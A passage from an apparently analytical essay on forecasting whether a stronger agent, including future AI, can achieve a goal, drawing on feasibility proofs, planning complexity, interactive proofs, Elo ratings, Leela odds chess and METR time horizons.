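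The researchers gave the altered tasks to nine models and told them to judge first whether each task was feasible and to stop if a required tool was missing. Averaged across four collections of tasks, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of wrongly carrying on, at 23.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the highest, at 73.9%. These rates correspond to the 20% attempt rate in the calculation above. If both models attempt 90% of feasible tasks, an attempt by GPT-5.5 would raise f from 0.3 to 0.62, but an attempt by Qwen3.5-9B would raise it only to 0.34.

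The models that were best at completing tasks weren't always the best at recognising when to stop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 59.6%, but carried on with 54.6% of the infeasible ones. GPT-5.5 completed only 51.1% of the original tasks and was the most selective. However, the largest Qwen3.5 model carried on with 44.7% of infeasible tasks, far fewer than the smallest, although their success rates were about the same. An agent much stronger than any of these might therefore be very selective, but the predictor would need evidence of that beyond a high success rate on feasible tasks.

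*Just Do It!?* (2025) gives a simple example of an agent attempting a goal it was assigned. A user asks an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to find a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", which is impossible because YouTube was founded in 2005. The agent sorts the videos by upload date and keeps scrolling. Someone watching would learn what the user had asked for, but not whether the video existed. An agent that chose its own goal would provide better evidence that the goal was feasible, because it could at least have chosen something else.

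Even a freely chosen attempt directly shows only what the agent believes. Bob can infer "there is cheese" from "Alice thinks there is cheese" because he assumes that she knows everything he knows. If he ate the last of the cheese this morning and she doesn't know, her walk to the kitchen shouldn't convince him that there is some left. The predictor also has to recognise what the agent is attempting, since Alice might be going to the kitchen for a glass of water. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a related problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on how well an observer who sees only that behaviour can predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

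Finally, the predictor often needs a forecast before there is any attempt to observe. In the example above, the predictor expects an attempt with probability 0.41, which would raise f to 0.66. But there is also a 0.59 probability of no attempt, which would lower f to about 0.05. The average is

0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30,

which is where the predictor started. It can't raise its estimate now by expecting to see good evidence later. Knowing that an agent wants something is not the same as seeing it try, and forecasts about AIs that nobody has built yet are all of this earlier kind.

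### Whether Yudkowsky's examples already include the condition

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that *Belief in Intelligence* already accounts for feasibility, since the passenger has to believe that his friend knows the city well enough to reach the airport. Nobody could know a city well enough to drive to a place that no open road reaches, so the passenger's belief already assumes that the airport is reachable.

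Predicting that Kasparov will win also requires judging that he can. The commenter who compared the driver to a thermostat wrote, "Knowing that he can, we can predict that he will." Here, "can" covers both Kasparov's skill and the feasibility of beating this particular opponent. One of the readers who argued about pinball similarly pointed out that we expect the ball to reach the hole only because there is a clear path down to it, and that we would expect it to end up somewhere else if a barrier blocked the hole.

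So the original examples do include the condition, and the predictor knows that it holds from ordinary experience of drives to the airport or of Kasparov's past games. The commenter who brought up the thermostat gave another example, a meet-up that several readers of the blog had said they would attend. He predicted that most of them had got there, without knowing where any of them lived or how they would travel. He could do this because people who say they will attend a local meeting usually manage to get there.

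When ordinary experience puts f close to 1, f × s is almost equal to s, so the forecast seems to depend only on the agent's motives and skill. Suppose instead that the friend is driving the passenger to an airport forty miles away, for a flight that leaves in five minutes. The friend is just as willing, plans just as well, and knows every street. The passenger will now predict that they will miss the flight, because he knows that cars don't travel at 480 miles an hour.

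The 2025 claim covers "whatever destination" an AI is steering toward. Yudkowsky and Soares might mean that a smart enough AI steers only toward destinations it has already found to be reachable. That reading makes the claim much more plausible, but the predictor can no longer identify the destination from what the AI wants alone. The predictor would also have to know which of those things are reachable, which requires the same list of reachable outcomes that it couldn't write before.

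We also learn much less from ordinary experience about goals that nobody has achieved. Suppose the world's best chemist wants to develop a drug that stops human ageing. Her record of finding molecules other chemists miss is good evidence about s. But the predictor could know everything about her career without knowing whether any molecule she could make would stop ageing, because that depends on human biology.

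## What a weaker predictor can prove about feasibility

For some goals, a predictor can learn a lot about feasibility by reasoning alone, even when the agent is far more intelligent. For others it can't. Nobody can work out whether a drug could stop human ageing just by thinking about it, for example. The predictor tries to find a floor and a ceiling, which are the lowest and highest chances of success it can justify. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, it has learned nothing about feasibility. It can safely forecast success if the floor is 0.9, or failure if the ceiling is 0.1.

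### The predictor's own best plan

Demski's Bob expects Alice to do at least as well as the best plan he can think of, and that plan gives him a floor. If the airport passenger and his friend both know a motorway route with a 90% chance of arriving on time, the passenger can expect at least that chance, whichever route his friend takes. The floor is the chance of success offered by the best plan the predictor knows:

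floor = max P(G | a), for a in the predictor's own plans.

The inference assumes that the plan is available to the agent too. The agent may lack something the predictor has. A world chess champion would have more trouble getting through your front door than you would, because you have the key. Other people may also treat the agent differently, as when a shopkeeper gives credit to a neighbour but refuses it to a cleverer stranger. The agent may also have another goal that rules the plan out. If the motorway route works only when driven at 90 miles an hour, a friend who wants to avoid a speeding fine won't take it.

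For very ambitious goals, the floor is usually close to zero because the predictor has no plan of its own. Someone who can't think of any way to stop ageing would have a floor of roughly zero for the chemist's project whether or not a drug that stops ageing could exist.

### Ruling out every plan at once

A ceiling has to hold for every plan open to the agent, including plans the predictor would never think of. A weaker predictor can sometimes establish one with a short proof. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. There are far too many arrangements to try by hand, but every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes need 31 squares of each colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and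 30 of the other. Anyone who follows this argument can be certain that even a superintelligence won't find an arrangement that works.

Cryptographers have a similar proof for the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random secret key of the same length. Letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, and counting starts again at 0 after 25. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and the recipient, who has a copy of the key, subtracts it to recover the message.

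Say an eavesdropper intercepts the ciphertext QXHB. If the key was YEHD, the message was STAY. If the key was LMDX, the message was FLEE. For every possible four-letter message, exactly one key would have produced QXHB, and the sender picked the key at random from all 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. So for every message m,

P(QXHB | m) = 1/456,976.

Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis can't favour any of them. By Bayes' theorem,

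P(m | QXHB) = P(m).

If the eavesdropper thought before the interception that there was a 70% chance of STAY and a 30% chance of FLEE, she should think the same afterwards. Her best guess will be right 70% of the time, and no other agent that starts with the same information and has only the ciphertext can do better. A much stronger codebreaker could try every key in an instant, but would get a list of every four-letter message with no way to tell which one was sent.

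The ciphertext does reveal the length of the message. The proof also requires that the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never reused. If the sender uses the same key twice, the eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages, from which a skilled codebreaker can often recover both.

An agent could learn the message without breaking the cipher, by stealing the key, bribing the clerk who writes the messages, or waiting to see whether the recipient stays or flees. The proof's ceiling of 0.7 therefore applies only to working out the message from the ciphertext. Yudkowsky's distinction between logical and real games applies here too, since the proof is about a codebreaker who can only do mathematics.

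### Winning at Hex without knowing how

Hex is a two-player board game on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells, often 11 by 11. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board. Players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and stones never move. A player wins by connecting their two sides with an unbroken chain of their own stones.

A predictor who has never played Hex can prove that the player who moves first can force a win. The proof uses a "strategy-stealing" argument:

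1. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so Hex can't end in a draw.
2. Hex is finite and hides no information. If one player can't force a win, the other can always prevent it, and in a game without draws, preventing the opponent's win means winning. So one of the two players can force a win.
3. Assume that it is the second player, who has some winning strategy S.
4. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and pretend to be the second player. From then on she follows S, in mirror image because she owns the other pair of sides.
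5. If S ever tells her to play on the cell that holds her extra stone, she plays on any other empty cell and ignores that stone instead.
6. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, since it can only help to complete her chain or block her opponent's. So she wins.
7. Both players would then be able to force a win in the same game, which is impossible. The assumption in step 3 is false, and the first player is the one who can force a win.

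The argument works on a board of any size, but it doesn't identify any good moves. It never describes what S contains, and S turns out not to exist. On large boards, nobody knows a winning strategy. A predictor can therefore be sure that winning is feasible for the first player (f = 1) and still be unsure whether a particular player will find a way to win. The forecast f × s then equals s, the player's skill.

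Fraenkel (1996), in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*, describes a game in which f and s are even further apart. Two players take turns to choose four positive whole numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The first player must begin with a composite number, which is a product of two smaller numbers. The second player wins if

x₁ = (x₂ + 1)(x₄ + 1).

If x₁ is 15, for example, the second player can choose x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 4, because 3 × 5 = 15. A winning choice always exists, since every composite number has two suitable factors. But if the first player multiplies two enormous primes, the second player has to factor the result. RSA, a widely used cipher, relies on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. Fraenkel observes that the first player therefore wins in practice, despite having no winning strategy.

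Anyone who knows some algebra can therefore prove that f = 1 for the second player. The value of s is close to zero for a person with a laptop and close to one for an agent that can factor huge numbers quickly. The predictor can't prove that no such agent will exist, because nobody has ruled out a fast method of factoring on ordinary computers (Aaronson (2011), *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). A message encrypted with RSA, unlike one encrypted with a one-time pad, therefore has no proven ceiling against an agent of unknown strength.

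A proof that a player can win may also give no useful information about when. In Nimania, another of Fraenkel's games, the players start with one whole number. On the kth move, a player picks one of the numbers in play, lowers it by one, and adds k copies of the result. A number that falls to zero disappears. Whoever makes the last move wins. The first player can force a win from any starting number and can even move at random for most of the game. But when the game starts from a number n of 4 or more, it lasts at least 2^(2^(n−2)) moves. For n = 10, that is more than 10^77 moves, so winning by any deadline people care about is infeasible.

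### Checkers and chess

Noughts and crosses is small enough for a person to work out its value by hand, but checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10^20 positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Strong players had suspected this for decades, but proving it took dozens of computers and a project that began in 1989.

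The researchers first calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then with two pieces, and so on up to ten, which gave them a database of about 39 trillion positions. A second set of programs searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached a position with a known result. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, a tiny fraction of the positions in the game, because showing that a player can at least draw requires considering all of the opponent's moves but only one good reply to each.

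Mathematicians know which player can win at Hex but not how, whereas the checkers proof includes a strategy. A program that follows this strategy can get at least a draw against any opponent, playing either colour. A predictor who plays checkers badly can therefore be confident that no future agent, however intelligent, will beat that program from the normal starting position without cheating. This limit applies only when the opponent plays as well as the program. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, so an agent could sometimes beat even him, although checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly.

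The predictor also has to trust the computation, since nobody can check 10^14 positions by hand. The researchers verified their results as they went, and others independently confirmed some of them. When they compared the main lines of play with analysis by human experts, they found no errors in the computer's results and a few unimportant ones in the human analysis. They also argued that a mistake deep in the search would be very unlikely to change the final result. This is strong evidence, but it gives the predictor a little less certainty than the domino argument, because a person can check every step of that argument.

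Nobody knows the value of chess. It has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and checkers has only about the square root of that number. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invented new technology. Strategy stealing doesn't help either, because an extra move can do harm in chess. In some positions, every legal move makes the player's position worse. Most strong players expect that perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody has proved that White can't force a win, or even that Black can't. A spectator relying only on proof therefore couldn't narrow the probability that White wins between two perfect players to anything tighter than 0 to 1. We can confidently predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur because of its record against human players, not because of a proof about chess.

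### How hard it is to find out whether a plan exists

A predictor could close the gap between floor and ceiling by examining every plan or by finding a short argument that covers all of them. For most goals, there are too many plans to examine and no known short argument.

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) analysed a standard way of describing planning problems to a computer. The description lists actions and facts that can be true or false, such as "the door is locked". Each action requires certain facts to be true or false before the agent can take it, and changes certain facts when taken. The conditions favour the predictor, who knows the starting situation and the exact effect of every action. Nothing happens by chance and nobody else interferes. The question is whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal.

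With n facts there are 2^n possible situations, so 50 facts give more than 10^15. The table shows where Bylander's question falls among the standard classes of difficulty. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

| Class | What it takes to solve any problem in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Can a robot rearrange these stacks of blocks into those? |
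| NP | Polynomial time to check a solution, though finding one may take far longer | Does this very large Sudoku have a solution? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, though the time may be exponential | Does any sequence of actions reach this goal? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time, which may double whenever the problem grows by one | Can White force a win from this position on an n × n chessboard? |

Each class includes all the problems in the classes above it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has at most two requirements and two effects.

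Checking whether a plan exists takes little memory but may take a huge amount of time. Suppose a computer has to check for a plan of at most 1,024 steps from situation A to situation B. It can try each possible situation M as a halfway point, checking for a plan of at most 512 steps from A to M and another from M to B. It then splits each of those checks in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, each plan is at most one step long and easy to check. The computer only has to store one halfway point for each round, but with 50 facts it may have to try more than 10^15 halfway points every time it splits a check.

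Even very simple planning problems aren't fully understood. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which every action has only one requirement and one effect. Researchers know these are at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, but not whether they are in NP.

The difference between NP and PSPACE matters to a predictor who can ask the agent for help. If a goal's feasibility is an NP question, a stronger agent can hand over its solution and the predictor can check it, as with a completed Sudoku. For a general planning problem, which is in PSPACE, the shortest plan may be too long for anyone to read. Sometimes the predictor can still be sure that such a plan exists. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller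 one. A simple rule solves it for any number of discs, but 64 discs take 2^64 − 1 moves, or more than 500 billion years at one move per second. *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* makes the general point that a quick calculation may show that a plan exists even when nobody could produce it quickly.

Feasibility is even harder to determine when there is an opponent. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess, generalised to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete. The hardest EXPTIME problems provably take exponential time, so no fast algorithm can work for every position on every board. The equivalent claim for planning is only a conjecture because, as Bylander notes, nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE lies outside P.

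The number of possibilities doesn't explain this difficulty. In a game Fraenkel calls Scoring, two players start from a number and take turns subtracting 1, 2 or 3, and whoever reaches 0 wins. If they start from 1,000,000, the number of ways the game could go has more than 200,000 digits. But the second player can always reply so that the two subtractions add up to 4. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 4, the second player then reaches 0. Anyone who can divide by 4 can therefore prove that no agent, however intelligent, will win by moving first against an opponent who uses this strategy. Fraenkel made a similar point in 2006 about nim, which can have more possible moves than chess but has a very easy winning strategy. Scoring and nim have a regular structure that lets one short argument cover every line of play, and nobody has found anything similar for chess.

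These results describe the worst cases in a large family of problems, so they don't show that any particular question is hard. Fraenkel points out that researchers prove games such as chess and Go hard by constructing contrived positions, and that the simple or symmetrical starting position might be easier to settle. Many everyday planning problems are also easy. To rearrange stacks of blocks, a robot can always put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, so the predictor has a plan and a high floor on what a stronger planner can achieve. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. If the robot has to finish within 40 moves and the predictor's own plan takes 60, the predictor may not be able to tell whether a stronger planner could do it.

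The hardness of planning limits the agent as well as the predictor. Bylander remarks that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations, and for some goals even a very strong agent may fail to find a plan that exists. But this gives the predictor only limited reassurance, because proving a low ceiling is harder than finding a plan. The agent needs only one plan that works, which it might find through a lucky guess or a rule of thumb, while the predictor has to show that no such plan exists.

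### Proofs from a player nobody trusts

A stronger agent might be able to prove to a weaker predictor what is feasible, even if the predictor doesn't trust anything it says. Aaronson explains how with a story about Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard, and Arthur, a sceptical king.

Merlin shows Arthur two networks, G and H, each with 10,000 points joined by lines. He claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. There are far too many relabellings for Arthur to check, so he tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, scrambles its labels, shows Merlin the result, and asks which network it came from. If Merlin's claim is true, he can always tell. If it is false, the scrambled version could equally well have come from either network, so even Merlin has to guess. The chance that he guesses right k times in a row is 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million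 after 20 rounds.

Merlin has convinced Arthur that the goal of relabelling G to match H is infeasible for everyone. Arthur still doesn't know how the networks differ, and he couldn't prove the claim to anyone else.

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan to show that conversations like this can settle any question in PSPACE. This result is called IP = PSPACE, after "interactive proof". One such question is whether a player can force a win in a game that lasts only a polynomial number of moves, so Merlin could prove to Arthur who wins a game that Arthur could never analyse himself.

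The first step is to turn the game into arithmetic. In a game where every turn offers two moves, we score each possible ending 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it doesn't. We then work backwards, adding the scores of the two options when it is the agent's turn and multiplying them when it is the opponent's. A sum is positive if at least one option is good for the agent, and a product is positive only if both are. So the score of the starting position is positive exactly when the agent can force a win.

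A game of 100 turns has 2^100 possible endings, so Arthur can't calculate this score. Merlin states it and has to defend it. The method depends on writing the rules as a formula in which each move is a variable that equals 0 or 1. Arthur can also put in numbers that don't correspond to any move, such as 20, which makes it very hard for Merlin to lie consistently.

A small example that uses only sums shows how he catches a lie. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the formula 2x + y + 3xy takes the values 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. Merlin claims that the total is 11.

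1. Arthur asks for a formula in x alone that already includes both values of y. The true one is 7x + 1, which gives 1 when x = 0 and 8 when x = 1, for a total of 9. To defend 11, Merlin has to send a false formula, such as 5x + 3, which gives 3 and 8.
2. Arthur picks a whole number from 0 to 999,999 at random, say 20. Merlin's formula gives 103 for x = 20.
3. Arthur puts x = 20 into the original formula, which becomes 40 + 61y. Adding its values for y = 0 and y = 1 gives 40 + 101 = 141, so he knows that Merlin lied.

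The lines 5x + 3 and 7x + 1 meet only at x = 1, so Merlin would have escaped only if Arthur had picked 1, a one in a million chance. In a longer game, Arthur repeats the procedure for each move in turn, then evaluates the original formula once. A game with 100 moves takes roughly 100 rounds of questions instead of 2^100 calculations. The full proof needs an extra step to keep the formulas from becoming too complicated when Arthur has to multiply, but it catches lies in the same way. Merlin can also use the full proof to show that the agent can't force a win.

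A weak predictor could therefore, in principle, learn the value of a very complicated game from an agent it doesn't trust, but the theorem assumes conditions that most predictors don't have. Merlin has unlimited computing power, whereas real agents can be much stronger than the predictor and still be unable to calculate the numbers Arthur asks for. Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but it can't add up scores over every possible game. Aaronson also notes that Arthur's confidence depends on the physical assumption that Merlin can't spy on him while he scrambles the network. If Merlin could, he would be able to answer every question correctly even if the networks were the same.

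The method also requires someone to write down the complete rules. For the drive to the airport, the rules would have to include every road, the state of the flood, and how the police officer would respond to anything the driver might say. If they leave out the possibility of showing a ticket, Merlin could correctly prove that the driver can't guarantee reaching the airport in the game as written, and the driver could still get there by showing one. Even with complete rules, the proof would cover only what the driver can guarantee, and an officer who could stop the car might still choose to wave it through.

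Finally, Merlin has to be willing to take part. Some agents would refuse because they don't want to reveal their plans. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson partly solved this problem with a "zero-knowledge" method, which lets someone prove that they have a solution to an NP problem without revealing anything else about it. A robber who knew the code to a safe could therefore convince the banker that he knew it without giving it away. But he would probably prefer the banker not to know, so the banker can't conclude from his silence that the safe is secure.

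## Estimating feasibility from past results

When a predictor can't think of a plan and can't prove that none exists, past results may still help. Suppose the passenger's friend has arrived on time on 97 of 100 trips to the airport. The passenger can give tonight's trip a 97% chance without judging feasibility and skill separately. This works because a success rate estimates f × s averaged over the conditions of those trips.

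The average is only useful if tonight's conditions are similar to those on the hundred past trips. If the river has flooded, the passenger has to decide whether the 97% still applies. He can't tell from the number, because it would be the same whether or not any of those trips took place in a flood.

### Elo ratings

Chess players have long forecast games from past results. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, reduces a player's results to a single number. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

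E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects about 0.91, and one who is 800 points ahead expects 0.99. After each game, a player who beat the formula's prediction gains points and a player who fell short of it loses them.

Someone can use this formula without knowing how the pieces move. It also works for players who have never met, because ratings link them through other players' results. Players rated 1100 play those rated 1500, who play those rated 1900, and so on to the top of the scale. If a club player rated 1100 plays the engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, the gap is 2,449 points and the formula gives the human about 1 chance in 1.3 million. The formula is only a rough guide at gaps this large, but the human would almost certainly lose.

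All of these ratings come from games in which both sides start with a full set of pieces, and the formula has no term for a missing queen.

### Stockfish without a queen

In chess, giving "odds" means that the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal, rated about 1100, described playing Stockfish 14 at various odds. One reader wrote down forecasts before seeing the results.

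| Stockfish starts without | Reader's forecast of a human win | Games played | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its queen | 1% | 10 | about 90% |
| Both bishops | 0.2% | 4 | about 50% |
| A rook | 0.1% | about 50 | about 2% |

These samples are small, so two wins in four games are compatible with a true winning chance from about 7% to 93%. But if the true chance had been 0.2%, the probability of winning at least two of four games would have been about 1 in 40,000, so the reader was clearly wrong.

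At queen odds, titotal won simply by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Players conventionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30 points and the human has 39, an advantage of 30%. If they exchange all their knights and bishops, the totals fall to 18 and 27, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Rook odds were much harder because a rook usually does little in the opening. The human was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms until the extra rook came into play, and had usually lost most of the advantage by then.

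The value of a chess piece depends on who is playing, so a predictor can't repair the Elo formula by subtracting a fixed number of points from Stockfish's rating for each missing piece. According to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, a knight is worth about a thousand rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. In his games against his own students, it was worth about 600. For an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away by accident, it is worth perhaps 50.

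The reader offered two explanations for the failed forecasts. He had expected titotal to play like a normal 1100-rated player, not to adopt a plan designed for odds games. He also pointed out that Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network that had never trained on positions like these, since a normal game can't begin with a queen missing. He added that if this had helped the human, the experiment understated how large a handicap a strong player could overcome.

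### Engines trained for the handicap

The reader's second explanation turned out to be important. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that also uses a neural network, and volunteers have adapted it to play at odds on the website Lichess. Its ordinary networks had the same trouble as Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they played worse as more pieces were removed, especially bishops, which the network sometimes seemed to treat as still on the board.

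The project improved the bots in two stages, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. For the first year it relied on "contempt", a setting that makes the engine play as though its opponent were weaker. Contributors then trained much stronger networks for particular odds. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the training games were played at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play.

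The new network played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result at these odds and this speed came from the engine Komodo Dragon, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, later lost a blitz match to Leela 14 to 2 at knight odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook but lost that match too, 9.5 to 4.5.

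Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, estimated in March 2025 how strong a human had to be to break even with them. His figures are Lichess blitz ratings for games with five minutes each plus three seconds per move, with Leela playing White:

- queen odds: 2550
- rook odds: 3050
- knight odds: 3200.

The blogger titotal had a Lichess blitz rating of 1200 when they beat Stockfish at queen odds. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, had a rating of 3131 at the time.

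A year later, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started each game without its queen, and the human started without one knight. In the first 300 games, mostly at three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86%, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost by 25 to 32.

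Past results predicted this outcome quite well. In March 2025, Kaufman guessed that about fifty people could win a match at these odds, and Xiong's official blitz rating is above 2700, close to the top of the world list. But Kaufman based his guess on thousands of games by the same bots, at similar odds and speeds. Someone who relied on the 2023 games would have thought it absurd that an engine playing without its queen could trouble a grandmaster.

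The 2023 results accurately recorded what Stockfish could do, but they were poor evidence of what an engine could do, because a high failure rate can mean either that the goal was infeasible (a low f) or that the agent was bad at it (a low s). Leela's results show that Stockfish's skill was the main problem, at least in fast games. A record of losses is therefore weak evidence for an upper limit on feasibility. A record of wins is better evidence for a lower limit, provided that the later agent can do everything the winner did. Being stronger at ordinary chess isn't enough. Stockfish was far better at it than any human, but a human would still have been better at setting traps for titotal.

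How far the bots can go is unclear. Kaufman wrote in 2025 that there must be limits, but that the bots kept passing the ones people had expected. The rules set at least one limit, since no amount of training would let an engine checkmate anyone with just a king.

### Thinking time and who chooses to play

Leela's results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. In November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played the bots for prize money, offered for both wins and draws. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

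The Elo formula also works backwards, turning a score into a "performance rating". If p is a player's share of the points, then

performance rating = opponents' average rating + 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

Leela scored 22 of the 31 points (71%) against opponents with an average rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares this result with Leela's blitz games at rook odds against members of the world's top 50, most of them played at three minutes plus two seconds per move. Leela won 39 of those games, drew 11 and lost 9 against an average rating of 2714, a performance rating of 2909.

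With the same handicap, Leela's ratings at the two speeds were therefore almost 600 points apart. For a player rated 2600 at both speeds, the formula predicts a score of 14% against Leela at blitz and 83% at the slow speed. Anyone forecasting such a match needs to know the time control before estimating the engine's strength.

Even at one speed, a single rating doesn't describe Leela's strength well. In Jerusalem its performance rating was 2417 against titled players, about 100 points higher than against the whole field. The organisers attributed this to draws. Leela often lets an opponent who is far ahead draw by repeating moves, which weaker players accept and stronger ones refuse. Leela's true performance may also have been higher, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings.

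Online records have further problems because people choose when to play. Gillen, in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, sorted many Lichess games by odds, speed and the human's rating, and noticed that he won slightly more often than his own rating group. He suggested that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing stay interested. He also suggested that people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A commenter added that players may resign early, since the games don't affect their ratings and a rematch is always available.

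The first of these biases can be large. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one is especially good at odds games and beats Leela 80% of the time, while the other beats it 20% of the time. Their average win rate is 50%. If each plays until their first win, the first player needs 1.25 games on average and the second needs 5, so the website records 2 wins in every 6.25 games, or 32%. Collecting more games wouldn't correct this, because players like the second would still contribute four times as many games as players like the first.

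Gillen guessed that such effects inflated his estimates of Leela's rating by a couple of hundred points. In one of his graphs, a single user who had played over a thousand games produced a visible spike. These effects can't account for Leela's success, but break-even ratings from casual games are probably slightly too high because of them. Prize events reduce some of these problems because the players have a reason to try hard.

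### Playing for mistakes

A chess engine that starts without its queen almost certainly can't force a win, since strong players normally resign in such positions. But winning may still be feasible against a human who makes mistakes.

Stockfish looks for the move with the best result against the best reply, which is the right method against a perfect opponent. In a lost position, though, it picks the move that loses most slowly, and that move may make it easier for a human opponent to win.

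Suppose Stockfish is playing without its queen against a human and can either exchange rooks or set a trap that loses a pawn if the human sees it. If Stockfish expects the best reply, it will exchange rooks, because the trap would make its position worse. But if this human would miss the trap 30% of the time, setting it gives Stockfish a 30% chance of getting back into the game. Exchanging rooks gives it almost no chance and also helps the human carry out titotal's plan.

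The grandmaster Matthew Sadler similarly says of Leela that, in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension. The engine often has to accept an objectively worse position to get any chance of winning, perhaps by giving up a couple of pawns as well as the missing piece. A commenter on Gillen's data reported, with some uncertainty, that the odds bots used to get worse when they searched beyond about a thousand positions, because they then found the replies that refuted their best ideas. A human opponent would often have missed those replies.

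Leela also makes games long. It often aims for blocked positions in which the human can't make progress without giving back some material, and in the queen-for-knight games, wins against it took more than 70 moves on average. If a player has a 98% chance of avoiding a serious mistake on each move, the chance of avoiding one is about 55% over 30 moves (0.98^30) and 24% over 70. This calculation treats every move as equally difficult, and one mistake doesn't always lose the game, but it shows why a large advantage can disappear against an opponent that keeps setting problems.

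The same calculation explains much of why thinking time matters. If extra time raises a player's chance of getting through each move from 98% to 99.5%, the chance of getting through 70 moves rises from 24% to 70%. Lichess calculates an accuracy score by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

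Feasibility therefore depended on how often titotal would go wrong when an opponent tried to cause mistakes. Stockfish never played to cause them, so its games provided little evidence of how often that would happen.

### METR's time horizon

Predictors similarly use track records to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compares a model's success on many tasks, mostly in software, with the time skilled people need to do them. The model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

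As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, evaluators run each model about eight times on each task, then fit a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a ten-hour task and 20% on a hundred-hour task. The Elo formula has the same shape. Each task is like an opponent whose rating rises with the logarithm of its length.

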